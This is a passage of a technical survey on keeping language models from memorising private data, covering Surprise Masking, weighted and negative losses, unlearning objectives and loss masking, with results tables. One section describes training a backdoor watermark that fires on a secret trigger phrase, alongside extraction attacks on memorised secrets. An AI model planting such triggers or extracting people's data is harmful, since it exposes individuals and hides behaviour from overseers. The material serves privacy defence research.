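The simplest rule masks every token in at least one selected window. Here it masks the whole sentence, because the name and the digits raise the averages of their neighbours. Masking harmless tokens is called collateral masking. To reduce it, the trainer can mask a token only if at least k selected windows contain it. With k = 2, "Call" and the full stop are included in the loss again, while "Ingrid Falk on 555-0142 today" remains masked.

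Requiring windows to agree also makes the result sensitive to the threshold. If τ rises to 3.2, the last two windows are no longer selected. The tokens "014" and "2" then each appear in only one selected window, so the model trains on the digits that needed protection, while the word "on" is still masked.

In their main experiment, Tyagi and colleagues use four-token windows and select a token only if all four windows containing it are surprising enough. A token's effective score is therefore that of the least surprising window containing it. The first three and last three tokens of a text lie in fewer than four windows, so this rule can never select them directly.

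The last step, duplicate propagation, can still mask them. Once the trainer has masked a full run of n tokens, it masks every exact repeat of that run in the same group of records, and continues until there is nothing new to mask. This helps because a reference model that has just processed "555-0142" can easily predict it the next time, so the second mention gets a low score. The match has to be exact, though, so this step would miss "555 0142" with a space. In the main experiment, a group is all the records of one invented person, but many real datasets don't identify which records belong to the same person.

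### Global, local and prompted scores

The global version uses one threshold for all windows. The local version ranks each window against up to 32 neighbours on either side and selects it if it ranks near the top. If 3 of 60 neighbours are at least as surprising as a given window, its rank is 5%, and a cut-off of 10% would select it. This picks up small oddities in otherwise predictable text that a global threshold would miss. But some window always ranks near the top, so the local version also masks tokens in text with nothing private in it.

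The prompted version tries to separate private words from words that are merely rare. The reference model processes the text twice, once after an instruction to retain identifying entities and once after an instruction to remove them. The score is

s = log p(token | "retain") − log p(token | "remove")

Suppose a surname has a probability of 0.02 after the first instruction and 0.002 after the second. Its score is log 10, or about 2.3. An unusual verb with a probability of 0.002 both times scores 0, although it is as surprising as the surname was after the second instruction.

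The prompts helped little. They raised F1 from 0.280 to 0.286 on PIIBench, the large mixed benchmark of personal data. On CredData, the code files containing credentials, Tyagi and colleagues tested both versions on five groupings of credentials and programming languages. F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the global version and never exceeded 0.13 for the prompted one.

### Planted secrets in code

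The main training experiment, Code PII, simulates a company training a model on its users' code. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, has to learn ExStruct, a programming library released after the model's original training data was collected. It solved none of the ExStruct tasks before fine-tuning, so any success afterwards must come from the new data.

GPT-5.6 wrote tasks and working solutions, and the team inserted 100 synthetic values into them. The values belong to 25 invented people, each with a username, a workspace path, an account ID and a recovery credential. Each value appears in 100 chats, and 1,250 clean chats bring the total to 11,250. The team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 8 million. The reference model was GPT-OSS-20B before fine-tuning.

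The attacker gets 128 attempts to complete each value from its opening tokens, without the surrounding code. Extraction counts as approximately successful if one attempt differs from the hidden part by at most 35% of its length, in insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. The thresholds in the table run from lenient to strict:

| Private tokens masked | Usernames | Workspace paths | Account IDs | Recovery credentials | All |
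|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 94.7% | 86.7% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| 59% | 2.7% | 46.7% | 49.3% | 32.0% | 32.7% |
| 79% | 1.3% | 36.0% | 41.3% | 6.7% | 21.3% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Exact extraction fell from 54.3% to zero at the strictest threshold. But the mask has to cover nearly all the private tokens. When it covered four-fifths of them, the attack still recovered 41% of the account IDs. An oracle mask, which covers exactly the planted values, brought approximate extraction to zero, so the 2.3% that remained with Surprise Masking probably comes from the few private tokens it missed.

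Masking did not reduce coding ability. At least one of five attempts passed the tests on 60.6% of task prompts without masking and 66.9% at the strictest threshold, a difference small enough to be noise over three training runs. Randomly masking the same number of tokens gave no protection, with extraction between 66% and 80%. Goldfish loss, a method from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) that drops tokens from the loss regardless of their content, lowered extraction but reduced coding ability much more. Privacy Filter preserved coding ability but did little to lower extraction.

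Tyagi and colleagues also tried discarding every chat that contained a masked token, which left only 293 of the 11,250 chats. Extraction was 2.0%, about as low as with masking, but the model solved only 28% of the tasks. At least 957 of the 1,250 clean chats must have contained a token masked by mistake. Masking still let the model learn from the other tokens in those chats.

For pretraining, the team trained GPT-2-small (124 million weights) from scratch, then gave it ten passes over documents with the same secrets. Extraction fell from 97% without masking to 18%, then 2%, as the threshold became stricter, while random masking stayed above 90%. All of these models, including those later trained with masking, had first trained on 1.7 million tokens of Code PII text without any mask, so extraction can be low even if a model has already trained on the data unmasked.

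It is less clear how far the results carry over to real records. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same OpenAI group, shows how much such measurements depend on the design of the test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic emails containing four-digit codes. Codes that appeared only twice seemed detectable when other codes in the training data appeared up to 64 times. When every code appeared twice, exposure was no higher than for codes the model had never been trained on. In Code PII, every secret appears 100 times and the attacker never has the preceding source code, so it tests only one of many combinations of conditions.

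More encouragingly for Surprise Masking, the same paper found that training a model to output a secret produced very little memorisation when the input already contained the secret, because the model could copy it. If this also holds within a document, a repeated phone number left unmasked because the reference model can copy it may do little harm. Nobody has tested this directly for Surprise Masking.

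### Habits that identify a programmer

A person's style can identify them even where no name or number appears. The second experiment, Code Quirks, uses 4,000 working programs by ten synthetic users, each with one harmless habit, such as ending statements with semicolons in Python or doubling parentheses. Tyagi and colleagues used the local version with two-token windows and measured how often at least one of five generated solutions displayed a user's habit. After fine-tuning, the results were:

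| Mask | Tasks displaying the habit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 35.0% |
| Surprise Masking | 1.3% | 38.3% |
| Oracle | 1.0% | 39.2% |
| Random, same number of tokens | 8.5% | 37.8% |
| Goldfish, about 1 token in 3 | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| Privacy Filter | 23.9% | 40.0% |

Privacy Filter has no category for semicolons, so its failure here is unsurprising. Random masking did much better than in the first experiment, perhaps because a model has to learn a habit from many scattered tokens, whereas a secret is one fixed string. With only 60 tasks, differences among success rates of 35% to 40% mean little. Stricter thresholds did hurt task performance. One lowered the display of habits to 0.8% but also cut the share of tasks solved to 20.6%.

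Results were less favourable in pretraining. The display of habits fell from 32.4% to between 4% and 8%, but perplexity on correct solutions rose from about 3.3 to 3.8. The oracle mask reduced the display to 2.2% without this rise in perplexity, so the rise came from masking the wrong tokens.

### Where surprise is a poor guide to privacy

Tyagi and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well the score ranks unwanted content above the rest. They ranked tokens, characters, lines or whole statements, depending on the test, so the AUCs are only roughly comparable.

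| Test | What the score should find | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | Useless lines inserted to manipulate a model | 0.99 |
| CredData | Credentials in real code | 0.90 |
| Code PII | Planted private values | 0.88 |
| Code Quirks | Traces of a user's habits | 0.78 |
| PIIBench | 82 types of personal information | 0.66 |
| RAT-Bench | Details that identify a person in a transcript | 0.57 |
| RedacBench | Statements that a given policy forbids | 0.53 |

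Sensitive tokens are easier to find in code, because its syntax is predictable and a password stands out. Ordinary prose contains many tokens that are surprising but harmless. In Ingrid Falk's sentence, for example, "Call" and "today" both have a higher loss than the last digit of her number.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) collects 514 texts written by people and 187 security policies, and breaks the texts down into 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. It is hard for another reason, because whether a statement is forbidden depends on the policy, and the reference model may assign high probability to the statement's wording. RAT-Bench is similarly hard because several common facts can together identify one person. After light masking by surprise, an attacker still identified the person in 90% of RAT-Bench transcripts. Masking by Privacy Filter's scores, with the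 same budget, reduced this to 45%.

A high AUC can also be misleading. On CredData the global score has an AUC of 0.900 but an F1 of only 0.471. The two can differ this much because credentials are rare, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect AUC. Suppose a file has 10,000 characters, of which 200 belong to credentials, and a threshold catches 160 of those while marking 3% of everything else. That 3% is 294 characters, so most of the masked text is harmless, and F1 is 0.49. Even with a separate threshold for each type of credential, F1 on CredData reached only 0.504, which is better than two rule-based scanners but worse than Privacy Filter and CredSweeper, a specialised credential detector.

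How much such false alarms harm training depends on how useful the masked text was. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that much of it may be gibberish. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best results, and even documents with their words in random order helped. These results give some reason to doubt that masking gibberish is harmless, but the evidence is only indirect, because the filters removed whole documents and far more text than Surprise Masking does.

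Surprise Masking may also affect some dialects more than others. Filtering by perplexity is a common way to clean web text, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can remove minority dialects and languages with little written material. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters of several kinds and found 13 of them more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. Surprise Masking would keep such text as context, but might train the model less on the constructions that distinguish it. This is a serious worry because a dialect is also a set of recurring habits to which a reference model may assign low probability, and the Code Quirks experiment shows that the method can suppress such habits almost completely. Tyagi and colleagues ran their training experiments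 only on code, so the effect on dialects is unknown.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled data

Since surprise works well on some data and badly on other data, Tyagi and colleagues recommend checking it on a labelled sample before training. For Code PII fine-tuning they used 540 labelled examples. The procedure is:

1. Label the private passages in a sample that resembles the training data as closely as possible.
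2. Score the sample and vary the threshold, recording the share of private tokens masked and the share of harmless tokens masked with them.
3. Choose the threshold that masks enough private tokens at an acceptable level of collateral masking. AUC alone doesn't settle this.
4. Check the choice on a second labelled sample, using the complete method with agreement and propagation.
5. After training, measure extraction and task performance separately, because good coverage doesn't guarantee either.

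If no threshold gives an acceptable balance, they advise using another method. They suggest starting with the global version for code and the local version for more varied text.

The check was usually reliable. Across the two code experiments, coverage estimated on the sample correlated with actual coverage at above 0.92, and in nine of eleven settings the AUC on the sample was within 0.03 of the AUC on the data in question. The worst exception was RedacBench, where the AUC fell from 0.74 on the sample of 22 synthetic documents to 0.53 on the real ones. A threshold tuned on one kind of data can also perform worse on another. When the team tuned it on back-end programming languages and applied it to others, F1 dropped from 0.489 to 0.319.

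The need for labels makes the method less attractive. Someone still has to mark what is private in several hundred examples, and the trainer could use those labels to fine-tune a detector instead, which worked clearly better on PIIBench. The Code PII comparison included only the unadapted Privacy Filter, so it doesn't show whether scoring by surprise would still do better than a detector trained on the same 540 examples.

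## Turning a score into a weight or penalty in the loss

Dropping every token above a threshold, as Surprise Masking does, is one way to act on a score. It is a special case of a weighted loss:

L(θ) = Σₜ w(sₜ) · (−log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)), with w(s) = 1 − λs

Here s is the sensitivity score, from 0 for a harmless token to 1 for one that is certainly private, and λ sets how much the score counts. A weight between 0 and 1 slows the learning of a token, and a weight of 0 stops it. A negative weight reverses it, so that training lowers the token's probability. (In this section, "weight" means this multiplier, and the numbers inside the network are its parameters.)

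Ordinary training pushes up the correct token's logit (its raw score) with strength 1 − p, and the weighted loss changes that strength to w(1 − p). The table applies this to the sentence about Ingrid Falk, using λ = 1.25, the same probabilities as before, and made-up sensitivity scores.

| Token | p | s | w | Weighted loss | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
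| Ingrid | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Falk | 0.0002 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 555 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| - | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 014 | 0.001 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.7 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.6 | −0.23 |
| today | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| . | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The model learns "Ingrid" at half strength, gets no direct training signal from "Falk", and learns to avoid the last four digits. The negative weight lowers its probability for "014" at nearly full strength, even though that probability is still no better than chance.

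### What a fractional weight can achieve

Suppose a context, meaning everything the model has read up to a given position, occurs only once in the training data, as "Call Ingrid Falk on 555-" probably does. The only loss term for the next token is then −w log p, which is smallest at p = 1 for any positive w. Lowering the weight shrinks the gradient but doesn't change its direction, so it only delays memorisation. Under plain gradient descent, ten passes at weight 0.1 move the model about as far as one pass at weight 1, as long as the gradient changes little over those passes. The private values in the Code PII experiment each appear 100 times, which at weight 0.1 would still amount to about ten repetitions at weight 1.

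Experiments with classifiers support this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks trained with different class weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (82% and 78%). The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

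Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, derive the delay for a simplified network, in which the time to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its weight and the end point is the same for all positive weights. They wanted the network to learn rare classes sooner, whereas a privacy weight is meant to make a model learn rare strings later, but the arithmetic is the same. A delay can be enough if the model sees each document once, but it is much less reassuring when a hospital fine-tunes a model on a small set of records for many epochs.

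Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, gives fractional weights some lasting effect. In a toy model with a single logit z, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a penalty of 0.005z², the best p is about 0.97 at weight 1 and 0.84 at weight 0.1. Byrd and Lipton found a similar effect in real networks, but they object that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. Another option is to change the loss. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang (2021) attributes the fading of the weights' effect to the shape of the cross-entropy loss (the −log p used here) and shows that weights keep their effect under losses with a different tail.

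The result is different when several continuations share a context. If the weights on all occurrences of continuation k add up to Wₖ, the loss is smallest at

pₖ = Wₖ / Σⱼ Wⱼ

Suppose "Call me on" occurs ten times in a company's emails, nine times before a weekday and once before Ingrid Falk's number. With equal weights, the model should give "555", the first token of her number, a probability of 10%. If that token's weight is reduced to 0.1, the optimal probability falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%. Someone sampling from the model would then need about 270 attempts, instead of 29, for a 95% chance of seeing the number at least once.

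This protection has two limits. Only relative weights matter, so if the other nine continuations were also phone numbers at weight 0.1, the optimum would return to 10%. Also, once the model has produced "555-", the context is unique again and the optimum for "014" is 1, so an attacker who already knows the first three digits bypasses the protection entirely.

Soft weights did poorly in the only large test on personal data among these studies. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, scoring each sentence by how much personal data a detector found in it. Two methods that turned these scores into soft weights reduced the personal data in the models' output only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. The test counted anything that looked like personal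 data, whether or not it came from the training text, so it measures how readily a model produces such text more than how much it has memorised.

### How optimisers and normalisation change the weights

Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all the gradients reaching a parameter shrink tenfold, so does the average, and the step stays the same size. A weight of 0.1 may therefore not even slow learning in parameters that only private tokens affect, such as those representing a rare surname. Most parameters receive gradients from many tokens, so a lower weight still reduces the private token's share of the update. Adam does not undo a weight of 0, because dividing a zero gradient still gives zero.

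Normalisation can also weaken the effect, because some training code divides the total loss by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tokens. In a batch of 1,000 tokens of which 100 have weight 0.1 and the rest have weight 1, the sum is 910, so the private tokens' effective weight rises only to 0.11. But if the batch is a phone list in which every token has weight 0.1, the division cancels the weighting. Negative weights can make the loss undefined. For example, if 200 tokens have weight 1 and 800 have weight −0.25, the weights sum to zero. Dividing by the number of tokens avoids both problems.

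### Three ways to push a probability down

Several loss terms can lower a token's probability p, and they differ mainly in the values of p at which their gradient is largest. For any term f(p), the gradient with respect to the token's logit z is f′(p) · p(1 − p), because dp/dz = p(1 − p).

**Gradient ascent** gives the token a negative weight. With w = −1 the term is log p, so f′(p) = 1/p and the gradient is 1 − p. The downward push is weak when p is near 1 and approaches full strength as p falls to zero. *Unlearners Can Lie*, a 2026 paper on honesty after unlearning, points out that this objective has no lower bound, since log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute damage to the model's other knowledge to the factor 1/p, which puts most of the weight on tokens the model has already forgotten. To correct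 this, they multiply each token's term by p^α, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With α = 1, the gradient becomes p(1 − p), which fades as p approaches zero.

**Unlikelihood** uses the term −log(1 − p), which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced to stop models from repeating themselves. Here f′(p) = 1/(1 − p), so the gradient is simply p. It pushes hardest on tokens the model is sure of and stops as they become improbable. If the trainer keeps the ordinary loss on the same token and adds unlikelihood with strength α, the total −log p − α log(1 − p) is smallest at

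p = 1/(1 + α)

With α = 99, the optimum is 1%, even in a context that occurs only once. A fractional weight cannot do this.

Unlikelihood depends on accurate scores, because it also pushes hard on harmless tokens that a detector marks by mistake. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that it can destabilise training when it acts on punctuation and spaces, which models predict with near certainty. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the instability to the gradients on the other tokens' logits, which contain the factor p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the marked token. That factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, but it multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1 − p, so the total push on them is p and never exceeds 1. The loss can still become infinite if the computer rounds p to 1.

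**UNDIAL**, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, sets a target for the model to reach. A copy of the original model computes its logits, and the trainer subtracts a number γ from the logit of the unwanted token. The new model then learns to match the resulting probabilities, which stay fixed throughout. If the original probability was p₀, the target is

q = p₀e^(−γ) / (p₀e^(−γ) + 1 − p₀)

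The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's probabilities. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit is p − q, where p is the model's probability for the token and q is the target probability. Training therefore lowers p when it is above q and raises it when it is below q. With p₀ = 0.99, γ = 3 gives q = 0.83, so greedy decoding would still produce the token, while γ = 10 gives q = 0.0045.

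The table compares the downward push at four probabilities, using γ = 10 and p₀ = 0.99 for UNDIAL.

| Method | Gradient on logit | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Gradient ascent weighted by p | p(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| UNDIAL | p − q | 0.986 | 0.496 | 0.006 | −0.003 |

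For a secret that the model has memorised almost perfectly, gradient ascent starts slowly and speeds up as the secret's probability falls, while unlikelihood and UNDIAL start quickly and slow down. UNDIAL also has the advantage that its target preserves the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. However, it needs a sensible original model. If that model has never learned the private token, p₀ is already low and there is little to subtract.

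Dong and colleagues also tried a version that applies the loss only to nouns and named entities, in effect a crude sensitivity score. This version balanced forgetting and fluency better than treating every token alike.

### PrivacyMind's penalty on listed words

Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivacyMind*, tested an early penalty on personal data during fine-tuning. A detector lists all the single tokens and two-token sequences in the training set that belong to names, organisations or addresses. At every position in every text, the trainer adds up the probabilities the model gives to the listed items and adds this sum to the ordinary loss L₀:

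L = L₀ + Σₖ Σ_v p(v at k) + Σₖ Σ_(u,v) p(u at k) · p(v at k + 1)

where v runs over the listed tokens and (u, v) over the listed pairs.

The single-token penalty is too weak to stop the model from learning a listed token that is also the correct next token. If the model gives that token probability p, the ordinary loss pushes its logit up with strength 1 − p and the penalty pushes it down with strength p(1 − p), so the net push is (1 − p)² upward. The term for pairs lowers the optimum, but only to about 0.62 for each token of a two-token name. This assumes that L₀ adds up the losses of all tokens. If it averages them, the penalty counts for more, and in a ten-token sentence the single-token term alone would lower the optimum to 0.1.

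Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models for five epochs on three sets of medical questions and answers. They measured leakage as the share of tokens in the models' answers that a detector marked as personal data. They measured answer quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

| Data | Model size | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalty | ROUGE-1, ordinary | ROUGE-1, penalty |
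|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical flashcards | 7B | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.463 | 0.458 |
| Medical flashcards | 13B | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.475 | 0.467 |
| WikiDoc textbook | 7B | 2.6% | 1.7% | 0.174 | 0.195 |
| WikiDoc textbook | 13B | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.188 | 0.179 |
| WikiDoc patient information | 7B | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| WikiDoc patient information | 13B | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.286 | 0.276 |

(The paper gives the last reduction in leakage as 15.7%, but the scores printed beside it imply about 31%.)

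Leakage fell in all six cases, and quality dropped slightly in five of them. Deleting the personal details before training reduced leakage further in five cases and by the same amount in the sixth, though it usually lowered quality more. The leakage score is a poor measure of memorisation because it counts any name in an answer, including one the model made up.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may distort what the model knows. Personal details are mostly nouns, so a model that avoids the right noun tends to produce another, which "unquestionably distorts the original knowledge". A fixed list makes this worse because it ignores context. They contrast "Bill Gates founded Microsoft", which is public knowledge, with a sentence about an Alan Gates going to hospital. If the list contains "Gates", the penalty applies equally to both sentences.

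### Choosing the weights and when to apply them

Hard masks are better for strings in unique contexts, such as phone numbers and passwords, because the model still learns them at any positive weight. Soft weights are better for ambiguous words that occur in many contexts, such as first names and dates. If s is a classifier's probability that a token is private, weighting its loss by w = 1 − s has the same average effect as masking the token at random with probability s. Random masking would leave a number with s = 0.9 unmasked in about ten of 100 appearances.

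The two can be combined in a clipped weight:

w = max(0, 1 − λs)

With λ = 1.25, this halves the weight of a token with a score of 0.4 and masks every token scoring 0.8 or more. The weight never becomes negative, so λ can be raised without causing gradient ascent. Trainers should also check their code for other weighting schemes. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) shifts training away from common tokens to reduce memorisation. That may work against a privacy weight, because names and numbers are usually uncommon.

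Masking should begin with the first training step, because it does not undo what the model has already learned. Korbak and colleagues found related evidence with conditional training, their most successful method, which labels each sentence as good or bad and then asks the model for good text. The personal-data score of the model's output was 0.0013 when they used the method throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they used it only for the last tenth.

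Gradient ascent should not begin that early, since it would push down tokens that the model has yet to learn, like "014" in the first table. Unlikelihood can run from the start because it has almost no effect while p is small. Another solution is to wait for signs of memorisation. *TRAP* (Roth, 2026) does this with a penalty that applies only where the model assigns a token a higher probability than a reference model does.

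### Signs of over-suppression

When training lowers a token's probability, the total probability of the alternatives rises. Under both gradient ascent and unlikelihood, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that calls this "probability squeezing". If 1234 is the second most likely continuation after "555-", suppressing Ingrid Falk's number makes the model give out 1234 with confidence, and that number may belong to someone else. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that gradient ascent can also make models answer "I don't know" when they shouldn't.

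Stronger suppression makes the model's writing worse. Dong and colleagues applied several methods to GPT-Neo 125M, using passages from the Pile that attackers can extract from models of this family. They measured extraction as the average overlap in three-token sequences between the model's continuation and the original passage. They measured writing quality with MAUVE, which gives higher scores to generated text that more closely resembles human writing.

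| Method and setting | Extraction | MAUVE | Repetition | Perplexity | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 | 17.2 | 0.503 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 | 10.5 | 0.489 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 | 3.4 | 0.404 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 | 32.6 | 0.500 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 | 65.6 | 0.499 |
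| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.005 | 64.6 | 0.498 |

At its strongest setting, gradient ascent eliminated extraction by making the model repeat itself almost constantly. Perplexity improved because repetitive text is easy to predict, so anyone monitoring only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better. Much of the damage also didn't show up in the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice. At the milder setting, their average fell by only 0.014, while MAUVE fell by more than four-fifths. UNDIAL did far less damage, though MAUVE still fell by more than a third at γ = 10. Raising γ to 30 changed little, as expected when the target probability is already close to zero.

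Suppressing a secret too strongly can also reveal it. If gradient ascent makes the true last four digits the least likely of the 10,000 candidates, an attacker who can score them all only has to pick the least likely one.

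## Masking or suppressing marked personal data

A trainer who already knows which tokens are private can give them weight 0 in the loss and otherwise train as usual. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested this on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They replaced the sign-offs of 100 emails with one invented signature containing a name, an employer, a street address, a phone number and an email address. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) on the collection for three epochs, once with the ordinary loss and once with every token of the signature masked.

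A second experiment used a backdoor watermark, a fixed response that a model's owner trains it to give to a secret trigger phrase so as to prove ownership later. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted a three-word trigger into 100 emails and ended each with a line announcing the watermark. They masked the trigger and left the watermark line in the loss. In both experiments they drew 100 random samples per test:

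| Prompt | Text they looked for | Ordinary loss | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best Regards" and the invented name | Whole signature | 100% | 0% |
| A single space | Whole signature | 47% | 0% |
| A single space | Trigger phrase | 6% | 0% |
| Trigger phrase | Watermark line | 75% | 89% |

Kosireddy and Lucas call loss masking "highly effective" because the masked strings never appeared in the samples. The oracle mask in the Surprise Masking experiments also brought extraction to zero. But this test is easy to pass. They planted the strings themselves, so no detector could miss one. They counted only verbatim copies of the signature, so a sample with the right phone number and a wrong street would count as safe. And a model that produced the signature in 1% of samples would still have a 37% chance of producing none in 100 samples.

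### Replacing repeated addresses

*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) also uses Enron emails. Despite its name, the method edits the text and then trains on all of it, rather than masking the loss.

The method keeps the first occurrence of each email address in the training set and replaces every later one with an invented address. The replacement keeps one randomly chosen part of the original (first name, surname or domain) and fills in the rest from lists. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. The aim is to reduce repetition, which is severe in this collection. Across 10,000 emails, there are 24,480 distinct addresses, and the most common one appears 879 times.

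Joshi and Smith fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) for three epochs. At 30 points during training, they prompted the model with the openings of 16,000 ordinary web pages and counted how many Enron addresses it produced under greedy decoding. They compared the method with a form of deduplication that removes email headers containing repeated addresses.

| Training | Addresses extracted | Perplexity on unseen Enron emails |
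|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeats replaced | 0.049% | 6.80 |
| Headers with repeats removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |

The headline figures are an 80.81% reduction in extraction and a 5.73% rise in perplexity. The averages in the table imply a reduction of 84%, so the 80.81% figure is probably an average of the reductions at each point. GPT-Neo 1.3B gave similar results, with 80.42% less extraction and 7.08% higher perplexity. Part of the rise in perplexity may be desirable, because the unseen emails presumably contain some of the same addresses, and a model that has memorised fewer of them predicts those emails less well.

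The number of addresses the model generates when prompted with unrelated web text drops from about 75 to 12. An attacker who has the words before an address could extract many more, because the model still trains on the first occurrence of every address at full strength and may have learned it. An address that appears only once gets no protection.

The replacements also carry information. If an address appears 879 times, about 290 of the 878 replacements keep its surname and about as many keep its domain, and the surrounding text still concerns the same person. The model also learns hundreds of false addresses, some of which may belong to real people. If the trainer can mark every occurrence, loss masking avoids both problems because it leaves the text intact and never trains the model to produce an address. Joshi and Smith did not compare replacement with loss masking.

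### What a masked token can still teach

A masked token remains in the context, and gradients from the loss on later tokens pass through the computations the model performs on it. So the weights can change in ways that depend on a string the model was never trained to predict.

In the watermark experiment, with the trigger masked, the model never produced it in 100 samples, but when a prompt contained the trigger, the watermark followed 89% of the time. Kosireddy and Lucas present this as a success because the owner's trigger stays secret and still works. If the trigger were a patient's name and the watermark a diagnosis, anyone who guessed the name could confirm it and obtain the diagnosis.

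An attacker who can compute probabilities could use this more systematically. Let b be the text before a masked value, a the text after it, and c a candidate for the value. The model's probabilities imply

p(c | b, a) ∝ p(c | b) · p(a | b, c)

Masking withholds training only from the first factor, the probability of the private value given the text before it. Suppose the model gives the rest of Ingrid Falk's record a probability of 0.6 when her true phone number fills the gap and 0.2 with any other number. This second factor triples the true number's score relative to the others. That barely helps an attacker choose among 10,000 candidates, but it could be enough to decide between two. The effect should be largest when the later text depends on the private value, as a salutation depends on a name, and close to zero when it would read the same with any value. Attacks that only have the model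 continue a prompt, like those of Kosireddy and Lucas, use only the first factor.

### Secrets that the model can copy

Fine-tuning a chatbot usually involves a lot of loss masking, even when privacy isn't a goal. The model reads the user's message but learns to predict only the reply. In the October 2026 canary study mentioned earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues investigated how masked input changes what a model memorises.

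Their simplest task is to rewrite a clumsy email as a formal one. Each canary combines an email and an invented sender with a four-digit code, and the code always appears in the reply, where the loss applies. What varies is the input, which shows the code, hides it behind a placeholder, or gives it in encoded form. After training, the team used three kinds of prompt:

- the input as it was in training, to see whether the model produces the code
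- the same input with the code hidden, to see whether it can recall the code from the rest of the record
- the same input with a different code substituted, to see whether it produces the new code or the trained one

The last two are counterfactual prompts, which separate copying from recall. A model trained with visible codes copied the code from the prompt. It completed every code on its own training prompts, but it produced the new code when another was substituted, and when the code was hidden, the true code ranked no higher than chance among the 10,000 possibilities. Testing only on the training prompts would therefore have wrongly suggested severe memorisation. After each code had appeared 64 times, all the models trained with hidden codes recalled all 64 secrets, while those trained with visible codes recalled none.

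The pattern held on tasks where fine-tuning improved the model's performance. GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' queries, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, learned to find buttons and fields in screenshots. Its canaries asked it to type out a reference code from a screenshot. The table gives median exposure with the code hidden at test time:

| Model | Code in the training input | Appearances | Exposure | Maximum |
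|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Visible | 64 | below 1.2 | 13.29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hidden | 16 | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visible | 128 | 1.39 | 14.29 |
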